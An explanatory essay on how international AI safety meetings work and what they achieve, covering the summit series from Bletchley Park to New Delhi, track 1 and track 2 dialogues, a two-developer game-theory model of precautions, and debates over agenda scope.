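# How to design international meetings on AI safety that produce useful outcomes

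## The kinds of international AI safety meeting and the main ones held so far

At an international AI safety meeting, people from several countries discuss the dangers of advanced AI or try to agree on what to do about them. Such meetings, official or unofficial, are called convenings. They range from closed talks between a few officials to the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which lasted six days and drew hundreds of thousands of visitors. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in its 2024 briefing *The AI Seoul Summit* that leading researchers had worked on AI safety for more than a decade, while senior policymakers had turned to it only in the previous few years.

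Most of the meetings concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, people everywhere can use or misuse them, and no government can test or restrain another country's developers on its own. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union therefore called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". They worried most about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about losing control of systems that do not follow human intent.

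### Who speaks, and for whom

The kinds of meeting differ mainly in whom the participants speak for. A minister who agrees to something at a summit does so on behalf of a state, while a professor at a private dialogue speaks for herself, which is often why the organisers invited her.

At a government summit, heads of government or ministers speak for their states. Companies, universities and campaign groups may also attend, but they speak only for themselves. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees from the eve of the first AI summit, includes 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and 40 companies and industry bodies.

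Diplomats use the term track 1 for any meeting in which people speak for their governments, so strictly a summit is a track 1 meeting too. In official bilateral talks, delegations from two governments meet, normally in private and on instructions from their capitals. These talks often end without a joint text, and each side may instead issue a readout, a short public account of the meeting in its own words.

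Track 2 meetings are unofficial and bring together private individuals from countries in conflict or rivalry, such as scientists, retired diplomats and officers, and think-tank staff. Participants can try out ideas that no government has approved, and they can sign a joint statement, though it commits only the people who sign. Track 1.5 meetings add serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity. This lets the officials listen and argue without anyone treating their remarks as government policy.

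At a scientific conference, researchers present and defend findings in their capacity as researchers. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists one in its programme for the Paris summit, the International AI, Science and Society Conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which ended three days before the main summit began.

The remaining kind is the technical meeting of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier AI systems and study their risks. Institute staff represent a public body, but they meet to work on test methods and data and have no mandate to settle policy. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit planned for the institutes to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to work together on testing guidelines (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The institutes' international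 network held its second meeting in Paris during the 2025 summit. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian government, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025).

Some members are no longer called AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

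One event can combine several of these kinds of meeting. In one week in February 2025, Paris hosted the scientific conference, a weekend of public events on AI and culture, a forum for companies and civil society, a plenary of heads of state and government, and the institutes' technical meeting.

### Hosts, sherpas, declarations and side events

The host is the government that calls the meeting. It sends the invitations, proposes the subject, chairs the sessions and usually leads the drafting. Hosts of the AI summits have also chosen the name, so Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". A host may share the chair, as South Korea did with Britain and France did with India.

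Hosts do much of their work before the meeting. The British government set out five objectives for its summit about eight weeks ahead, on 4 September 2023, and published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October. Two days later, seven leading developers released their safety policies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives these dates. France prepared for its summit on a larger scale. About 30 countries and international institutions sat on its steering committee, and more than 800 people took part in contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024.

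Heads of government do little of the drafting. Each has a sherpa, an official who negotiates the summit's results with the other leaders' sherpas beforehand. If the sherpas succeed, the leaders have little left to argue over when they meet.

The sherpas usually produce a declaration, a text that governments endorse at a meeting and that is not legally binding. Some hosts, such as France, have called it a "statement", but its legal status is the same. Endorsing a declaration requires no treaty procedure, so a country can add its name long afterwards. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting, although Britain had listed it among the confirmed attendees. Any count of signatories therefore needs a date.

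A commitment is narrower than a declaration because it is a promise by a named government or company to do a particular thing. The host may also publish a chair's summary, an account of the discussion that it writes on its own authority. Britain's summary of the Bletchley meeting listed ideas missing from the declaration, including that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it.

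Side events are meetings that other people organise in the same city as a summit and at about the same time. France expected more than 100 of them on 11 February 2025 alone, including a business day at Station F, a Paris campus for start-ups. Some have the host's official label, such as those Australia and Malaysia co-chaired in Paris on safe and responsible AI in their region. In New Delhi a year later, two Indian think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation and Carnegie India, brought Indian AI leaders together with funders and representatives from Africa and Asia to discuss ways of using AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank, describes that event.

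### The AI summit series

Governments have held four AI summits in one series since November 2023, and Switzerland has announced a fifth. Nobody planned the whole series in advance. Participants at the first summit looked ahead to two more, in South Korea and France. Fifteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) still described an "improvised sequence of summits", though it also described the series as a distinct forum for cooperation on AI governance.

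The country figures in the table are for governments that endorsed the main text, which is a smaller number than attended.

| Summit | Host | Countries endorsing, with date of count | Official theme | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 and the EU (November 2023); New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Risks of AI, especially at the frontier | Bletchley Declaration; scientific report on frontier AI; plan for state-led testing of new models |
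| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Leaders: 10 and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministers: 27 and the EU (22 May 2024) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plan for a network of AI safety institutes |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | Public service AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; platform for AI in the public interest |
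| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | 86 and two international organisations (21 February 2026); 92 countries and organisations together (2 March 2026) | People, Planet and Progress | New Delhi Declaration; voluntary commitments by 13 companies |
| Geneva, planned for 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | AI for prosperity and progress; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | None yet |

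About 150 representatives attended the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in 2023 at Bletchley Park, an English country house. Britain's stated aim, according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), was to consider the risks of AI and how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. All the countries there welcomed a British proposal for a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, to chair the group writing it. A smaller group of countries agreed with AI companies on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit.

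Seoul was a shorter follow-up that CSIS called a "mini summit". The leaders met online on the first day and the ministers met in person on the second, so there are two texts, each with its own count of signatories. The leaders' session was partly a check on progress, and the organisers planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises, according to the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI become severe, and aimed to have proposals before the Paris summit. China sent representatives but is not among the signatories listed in the closing press release, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

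The first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from regions including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by 7 February 2025. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum in the same place on the second day of the summit, with mostly the same people.

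The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French presidency's text of the Paris statement, lists 58 signatories, while Singh and colleagues give 57. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and the United States and the United Kingdom were among those that did not sign. The agenda was wider than at earlier meetings because France wanted safety to be one subject among several. Nine countries, including Kenya, Germany and India, founded a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. The signatories also reported plans for an observatory at the International Energy Agency to study AI's effect on energy use.

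The number of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi Declaration rose for more than a week. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026), from ANI, another Indian agency, gave the ministry's figure as 92 by 2 March. This figure includes organisations, so it is not exactly comparable with the 28 countries of Bletchley or the 58 of Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the text this time, as did China and Russia.

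NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a post on an Indian government site, reports that about 600,000 people attended the New Delhi summit in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries, while Brookings put the number of people at 300,000. By either estimate the event was far larger than Bletchley, and it included a trade exhibition as well as a meeting of governments. More than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers came, according to *Highlights from the AI Expo and Summit* (2026) in the government magazine New India Samachar. The 13 companies that signed commitments there promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly.

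The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre. According to NDTV (2026), Switzerland plans to hold it back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union.

### Other forums

Governments and experts also discuss AI in other places, some of them older than the summits:

- Expert dialogues are track 2 or track 1.5 meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023.
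- Official talks on AI between the United States and China opened with a meeting of the two governments' delegations in Geneva in May 2024.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which grew out of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, is open to all member states; the UN set its first session for July 2026.
- The G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in their 2023 Hiroshima process, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports under it.
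- AI for Good, which the International Telecommunication Union has run since 2017, is mainly a showcase for practical uses of AI in fields such as health care and disaster response.
- Military AI has its own summits, starting with one that the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in February 2023; the Paris statement, like the earlier summit texts, covers civilian uses only.

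## How a meeting can change what governments and companies do

No meeting on AI safety has so far been able to force a government or company to act, because the texts these meetings produce are not legally binding. The meetings can only have an effect indirectly, through what participants learn, what they come to expect of one another, or what they have to finish in time for the meeting.

A few months before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a workshop on what the summit might achieve. Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* sorts the answers into six kinds of outcome: joint statements by states, first steps towards new international institutions, publicity for British AI policy that other states might copy, company promises, wider understanding of the risks, and an agreement to keep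 meeting. Britain got something under most of these headings.

### Five routes of influence

One way a meeting can change behaviour is by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two laboratories in rival countries may worry about the same danger, and each may suspect that the other worries too, yet neither will act on a suspicion if acting is expensive. A joint public statement removes much of the doubt. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, suggest publishing a readout partly for this reason. Otherwise, developers in both countries might leave out safety measures because each side expects the other not to reciprocate. Governments can also create common knowledge at a summit. According to GovAI's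 *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, the Bletchley summit was the first time a group of countries that included China jointly acknowledged the particular risks of frontier AI.

A meeting also sets a deadline. Ministers dislike arriving at a summit with nothing to announce, so officials have to make decisions they have been putting off. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, recalled in UK AISI's fourth progress report that the science ministry had one AI researcher when he became chair of Britain's AI taskforce, the institute's predecessor, in June 2023. By 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the taskforce had tripled its research capacity and had work ready to show on the opening day, according to Hogarth (2023). Velasco and colleagues see the same pressure on companies, which promised in Seoul to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. The drawback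 is that a deadline favours measures officials can finish quickly, such as announcements, over those that take longer, such as budgets.

Working relationships are harder to observe. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that those formed at Bletchley were arguably as important as the promises made there. Many of the digital ministers were the first their countries had appointed, and many participants were meeting for the first time. Cuéllar was not a neutral judge, because he then led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told TIME that governments have protocols for talking to one another but had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023.

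Such relationships can limit how hard governments press companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials asked the leading companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and that the companies refused. The officials dropped the request because they had concluded that keeping the companies' goodwill mattered more than pressing them, since without it there would be no models to test.

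Meetings can also put evidence in front of people who would not have sought it out. According to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, Britain opened its summit with demonstrations by the taskforce, and its discussion paper, published the week before, included previously classified information. The scientific report that Bengio chairs continues this work between summits. Its advisory panel first met early in 2024, with 30 countries, the EU and the UN taking part. In the University of Oxford's collection of reactions to Bletchley, *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, compared the report with the work of the UN's climate science panel, though he wanted results faster than that panel delivers them.

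Finally, a meeting can start an institution or bring in money, either of which may have effects long after the meeting ends. Both are easy to count, and organisers who want to show results tend to count them.

### What makes an outcome useful

Counting what came out of a meeting gives the wrong answer if some of it would have come anyway. The counterfactual effect of a meeting is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. An outcome is useful if that difference is good and is worth more than the meeting's costs and the harm it did:

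net value = (what happened − what would have happened anyway) − costs − harm

A meeting can also change what governments and companies do by making them act sooner. If a government would have founded a testing body in 2025 and a summit leads it to do so in 2023, the summit deserves credit for two years of testing, not for everything the body ever does. GovAI makes this kind of claim in crediting the summits with swift progress, "potentially saving years" compared with the usual way of building international institutions.

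Meetings take ministers' attention and officials' time away from other work. Guest and colleagues also list harms that organisers may overlook. Participants may go home more excited about powerful AI than worried by it, and technical knowledge may spread to rivals or careless developers. Scientists may also lose credibility at home for meeting people their compatriots regard as adversaries.

Some critics judge the Bletchley summit much more harshly. Brent Mittelstadt, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, argued that its narrow idea of safety pushed aside a decade of work on harms that AI already causes. His colleague Felipe Thomaz described the summit and the American executive order of the same week as a lobbying success for the largest AI companies because, he argued, any requirement for government approval would keep small competitors out. Someone who accepts these arguments could agree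 that Bletchley had a large counterfactual effect and still think it was a bad summit.

### A two-player example

How much it helps to change people's expectations depends on what they stand to gain. For example, two developers might each be deciding whether to adopt a costly precaution, such as holding back a new model until outsiders have finished testing it. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, in units of whatever it cares about.

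| What the developer does | The other takes the precaution | The other skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the precaution | 10 | 0 |
| Skips it (assurance game) | 6 | 6 |
| Skips it (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 6 |

In the assurance game, skipping the precaution is worth 6 to the first developer whatever the other does. If the first developer thinks there is a probability p that the other will take the precaution, taking it is worth 10p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.6.

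Suppose p is 0.4 before a meeting, so the precaution is worth 4 and the developer skips it. If the meeting raises p to 0.7, the precaution is worth 7 and the developer takes it. If the meeting raises p only to 0.55, the precaution is worth 5.5 and the developer still skips it, even though the participants may truthfully report that trust has grown.

The other developer is making the same calculation, so each must also ask what the other expects of it. Reassuring one developer in private does little if the other has not heard the same thing, or does not know that its rival has heard it. Public reassurance can make the message common knowledge and so move both developers at once from an outcome where each gets 6 to one where each gets 10. Neither then gains by going back alone.

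Reassurance has to be accurate, though. If a developer leaves the meeting believing that p is 0.7 when it is still 0.4, it takes the precaution and earns 4 on average, instead of the 6 it would have earned by skipping. No developer in this game has a motive to mislead its rival, because one that intends to skip gets 6 whatever the rival does.

Changing one payoff turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that skips the precaution while the other takes it now gets 12, perhaps because it wins customers while its rival waits. Skipping is then worth 12p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 6p, against 10p for taking the precaution. The difference is 6 − 4p, which is never less than 2, so skipping is the better choice however much the developer trusts the other. Promises are also less credible, because a developer that plans to skip gains 6 by persuading the other to take the precaution.

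Talk alone therefore fails, and developers must face a penalty, d, for skipping the precaution, such as a fine, the loss of a market or a damaged reputation. A developer is better off taking the precaution only if d exceeds 6 − 4p, so the penalty must be more than 2 when p is 1 and more than 4 when p is 0.5. A meeting can still help by raising p, which reduces the penalty needed. With a penalty of 3, for instance, developers are better off taking the precaution once p passes 0.75. The penalty also has to reach the developer that skipped, so if inspectors catch only half of those who skip, it must be twice as large.

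Evidence on voluntary promises alone fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game, at least for promises that are expensive to keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%, and companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights and on reporting by third parties. These scores don't show what effect the promises had. Early signatories and members of the companies' own safety association tended to do best, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

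The model leaves out a lot. It has two equal players, but the real contest has many, and one may be far ahead. It has only one round, but developers who deal with each other every year can respond to a skipped precaution by skipping one themselves, which may act as a penalty. It assumes that the people at the meeting can decide for their organisations, though a scientist or a junior minister may not have that authority. The payoffs also ignore the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

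The analysis also leaves out that a meeting can change the payoffs. If evidence shown there convinces a developer that accidents are likelier than it thought, and that skipping the precaution is worth 3 instead of 6, then in the assurance game it will take the precaution whenever p is above 0.3, so it may do so without trusting its rival any more than before.

### Did Bletchley create the AI safety institutes?

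Trager listed the British and American AI safety institutes first among the concrete outcomes of the Bletchley summit. Enough of the dates are public to check whether the institutes resulted from it.

Britain had the money and the beginnings of a team before the summit. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Safety was one of the taskforce's aims, but ministers said more about growth, better public services and "sovereign" capabilities in the UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.

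The turn towards safety came in May and June, along with the plan for a summit. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May and surprised them by asking about the risks, according to TIME. He invited them to the summit and persuaded them to let the taskforce test their models before release. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records that when ministers appointed Hogarth in June, they made safety research "in the run up to" the summit a key focus. In September they renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and made Clifford vice-chair of its advisory board, to link its work to the summit preparations. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) reports both changes.

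Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) to a House of Lords committee. The formal launch on 2 November came with endorsements from companies and foreign governments, and put the Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

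These dates do not fit Hogarth's later claim that the demonstrations at Bletchley and the discussion paper led ministers to turn the taskforce into a long-term institute. Sunak had announced the institute before any delegate saw a demonstration, and only a day after the paper came out. Hogarth also credited the demonstrations and the paper with an agreement by nine companies to let governments test their next models before and after release. That is more plausible, though three of the leading companies had already agreed in May to early testing.

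Even without the summit, Britain would probably have had a government team testing frontier models, since the money, the chair and the access deal were all in place by June. It is less clear that the team would have become permanent so soon or focused so heavily on extreme risks. Most of this would have happened without the two-day meeting in November. But without the decision to hold a summit at all, the taskforce would have had no deadline and perhaps would have lacked its main reason for concentrating on safety. Some of the change was likely in any case, because Sunak's own worries seem to lie behind both the summit and the taskforce's change of direction.

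The American institute has a different history. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), written by a political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, starts that history with the testing access that the White House negotiated with companies in 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October then gave the Commerce Department new duties on AI safety. Vice President Harris announced the institute in Britain two days later, after Sunak had announced the British one.

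The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) ties the institute to the order and says the announcement "coincides" with the Commerce Secretary's attendance at Bletchley. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) instead presents it as part of Harris's visit. In GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, a commentator who followed the opening session was surprised that the U.S. and the U.K. had not worked together on one institute.

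Much of the institute's work would have gone to NIST, the federal standards agency, anyway. The institute sat inside NIST and was to put into practice a risk management framework that the agency already had. Bletchley may well have determined the institute's date and name, and it may explain why the government set up a separate institute that could pair with the British one. But even that is an inference from the timing, and an administration with an announcement ready will naturally make it where the audience is largest.

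It is easier to give an institute a name and a date than to fund and staff it. Congress never authorised or funded the American institute, Reich said, and it lived on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. He recalled that the director arrived in February 2024 and that he and several others joined in April. TIME estimated that the British institute had about ten times as much money. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, but TIME judged that it had yet to show that its tests made AI safer, since it often kept secret both the results and whether companies had acted on them.

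Cuéllar goes further and argues that the summit encouraged other governments to act. He cites the executive order, the G7's draft code of conduct and a new UN panel of experts. Keegan McBride of Oxford took the order and the G7 process as signs that Bletchley had failed, because they had undercut Britain's attempt to set the rules. The timing doesn't settle which of them is right. But the G7 had started its work in May 2023, before Britain announced the summit, and the White House said in July that it was drafting an order. The order and the code would almost certainly have appeared without Bletchley, though perhaps a few weeks later.

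### Research money after Puerto Rico

The clearest case of a meeting followed by new funding came before the summits. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought economists, lawyers, philosophers, and AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. Many of the participants signed an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial and came with a list of research questions. Elon Musk, who had attended, pledged $10 million later that month. The institute invited proposals, received nearly 300, and in July awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed about $1.2 million because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover.

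The meeting's organisers also ran the grants, and the pledge came within days, so the meeting is more clearly linked to the funding than the Bletchley summit is to any of its outcomes. The link is still uncertain, because Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and might have paid for research on it anyway. But without the meeting, he would have had no agreed list of questions and probably far fewer established researchers willing to apply. Open Philanthropy's contribution depended on those applications.

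Money raised at a meeting doesn't help safety if it is spent on other things. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the 2025 Paris summit "a successful fundraiser" and contrasts it with the tight focus on safety at Bletchley and Seoul.

### Expert networks

Meetings like the one in Puerto Rico may also matter because the same experts go on to advise governments. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share beliefs about what causes a problem and what would be good. When governments face something they do not understand, they turn to these people for advice. If the advisers in different capitals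 agree, their governments' positions tend to converge.

Haas had earlier studied the plan to clean up the Mediterranean and found that support was strongest in countries where marine scientists had gained positions in government. Emanuel Adler made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, also in 1992. In his account, American scientists and strategists worked out the main ideas of arms control around 1960, persuaded their own government, and passed the ideas to Soviet counterparts, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met. Guest and colleagues cite later work on the nuclear case as a reason to expect AI safety dialogues to help.

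When a government follows expert advice, the advice may not have caused its decision, because governments can choose their advisers and may listen to experts who recommend what they already wanted to do.

A further difficulty is that AI experts do not share the beliefs about causes that Haas's definition requires. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor of public management, saw a tension at Bletchley between people who fear for humanity's existence and people who take a more benign view. Reich calls machine learning an immature discipline, with far fewer professional norms than medicine or law. Mari Sako, who studies the professions at Oxford, was struck by the lack of explicit involvement of professional associations in the summit. Scientists in the nuclear age also had disagreements, but they agreed on what a bomb would do. Organisers of AI meetings may have to help build the expert community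 whose advice they hope governments will take. The international scientific report is the most sustained attempt at that so far.

### The charge that summits are symbolic

Many critics say summits are mostly for show. John Tasioulas, who heads Oxford's institute for AI ethics, thought the value of the Bletchley Declaration might be "largely symbolic", because its idea of safety had grown to cover almost every value and the work of turning values into regulation still lay ahead. McBride expected the declaration to have little impact. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the same institute, argued that agreeing AI is risky is not progress, because everyone already knew that. She said the summit would succeed if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and fail if it left only photographs and a vague text. Three more summits have since produced more declarations but no binding agreement.

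The delegates learned little from the statement that AI is risky, as Véliz says, but they all made it in front of one another. That can change what people do in an assurance game, where each side is willing to be careful if it expects the others to be. Her complaint stands where a developer gains by letting its rival be the careful one, because a statement with no penalty doesn't change that incentive.

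Martin defended the summit by arguing that the alternative was "nothing at all". This is too generous to Bletchley, because the taskforce, the G7 process and the American order were all under way without it. Trager's reply is better, because he pointed to the institutes, the scientific report and the presence of China. Of these, the report can most clearly be credited to the summit, since the countries at Bletchley agreed to it there and no government had commissioned one before.

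Even Tasioulas called China's presence perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. Several participants in GovAI's workshop had warned that there might not be another chance to include China, which is not a member of the G7 or the OECD. China has attended every summit since, but has endorsed only some of the resulting texts.

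## Choosing the subject and preparing the agenda

A summit's subject affects which ministers governments send, which companies attend, and what participants can promise. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit solely about the dangers of frontier AI. Every host since then has chosen a wider subject.

### How the subject changed

Britain limited its 2023 summit to AI safety. The UK government's notes on the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), begin with the misuse of frontier models and the risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Sunak told the delegates that a serious strategy had to start by engaging all the leading AI powers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The narrow subject probably helped him do that, because all of those powers had some reason to fear misuse and the agenda avoided trade and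 industrial policy, where they compete.

South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to safety on the agenda of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol expected generative AI to have a huge effect on society and said his country would pursue all three aims together (China Daily, 2024). The ministers included the new aims in the title of their text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), but the addition had less effect on the results. The company commitments and the planned network of institutes were both about safety, and Britain, which had started the summit series on that subject, was co-chair.

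France made the larger change by dividing its summit into five topics and putting safety inside one of them, trust in AI. In the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories gave priority to narrowing digital divides, the UN's development goals and open AI models. France also had a commercial interest in open models, because its leading developer, Mistral, releases them. Some of the new topics attracted money and partners. The commentary *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, from the think tank Research ICT Africa, reports $400 million for public interest AI and a coalition of 91 partners, including 11 governments, on AI's environmental impact.

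India then made the spread of AI the main subject of its summit. Brookings attributes the change to a widespread wish to share in the technology and a fear that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut people out. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). For governments of low-use countries, a summit on restraining frontier models is about other countries' products. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the New Delhi summit was deliberately kept open to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI.

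The United States had its own reasons to prefer adoption as the subject. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the governments in New Delhi that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. He instead offered them American chips, cloud services and models, and the administration presented new ways to finance the exports. A summit about adoption could satisfy both India, which wanted access to this technology, and the United States, which wanted customers for it. Safety remained in the declaration as a statement that secure, trustworthy and robust AI is the foundation of trust.

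Switzerland has partly returned to safety as a subject for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, making reliable and responsible development one of the summit's two priorities. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plans, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

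### How wide a subject should be

A month before Paris, Velasco and colleagues observed in their memo on the future of the series that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. They set out three possible scopes:

- Frontier AI only, as at Bletchley. The participants can make concentrated progress on risks, but the summit may look too negative and neglect the benefits.
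- Frontier AI and its benefits, with Seoul as the precedent. Participants could also discuss how the most capable systems might speed up science, or how to share access to them fairly.
- Frontier AI and other AI topics, as in Paris. The agenda can take in misinformation or cybersecurity in general, whichever systems cause the problem. More people find something of interest, but the host has to deal with many more technology companies and may get drawn into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

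Fraud with cloned voices, for example, belongs at a summit on AI in general, because criminals can commit it with cheap, older software. A meeting on frontier AI would cover it only if the newest models made such fraud much worse.

The memo recommends combining a core group on the governance of frontier AI with a wider programme, open to many more countries, on how AI can serve the public. The core group would consist mainly of governments with advanced AI industries, and leading companies would take part. Any political declaration would concentrate on the governance of frontier AI, because governments negotiate hardest over the declaration.

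The memo concedes that the split may draw an artificial line through AI governance. The split also puts most countries in the part of the summit where the least is at stake. Some of the contributors helped shape the original format. Henry de Zoete led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, Bengio chairs the scientific report that came out of it, and Don Wallace works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would sit with the core group. Their advice may still be right, but a panel from African ministries, for example, would probably have divided the work differently. India did not follow the advice, and the New Delhi declaration was mostly about sharing AI's benefits.

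### The dispute over a narrow subject

In *The AI Summit Series*, a post for GovAI, Velasco argues that a summit should have a narrow subject, mainly because attention is scarce. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several yearly AI meetings to attend, and they will not prioritize a summit that offers nothing distinct. Those who do come cannot follow five topics at once, so they either treat all five thinly or neglect some. A wide agenda also makes the next host's job harder, because that host inherits promises on unrelated subjects and has to decide which to pursue.

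She also notes that most of what the first two summits achieved concerned frontier AI, which no other major forum had made its main subject. The memo credits part of the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to its clearly defined scope. The comparison is loose, because that treaty was binding and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, while the AI summits can't bind countries or restrict trade.

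Critics reply that a narrow subject leaves out the people AI is already harming. Research ICT Africa complains that global safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections, which are immediate problems in its region. Mittelstadt made a similar complaint about Bletchley, but the objection is stronger for this region. Few of its countries build frontier models, so a narrow agenda gives them little influence and also neglects their immediate problems.

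One answer is that other forums can deal with those harms. Bengio and colleagues rely on this answer in their 2026 edition, which omits the bias, environmental, privacy and copyright issues covered in 2025 and aims to complement a new UN scientific panel with a wider brief. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* notes that the new edition touches only briefly on discrimination. This division of labour is reasonable if the other body does the work, but if it doesn't, the critics are right and the subject has been dropped.

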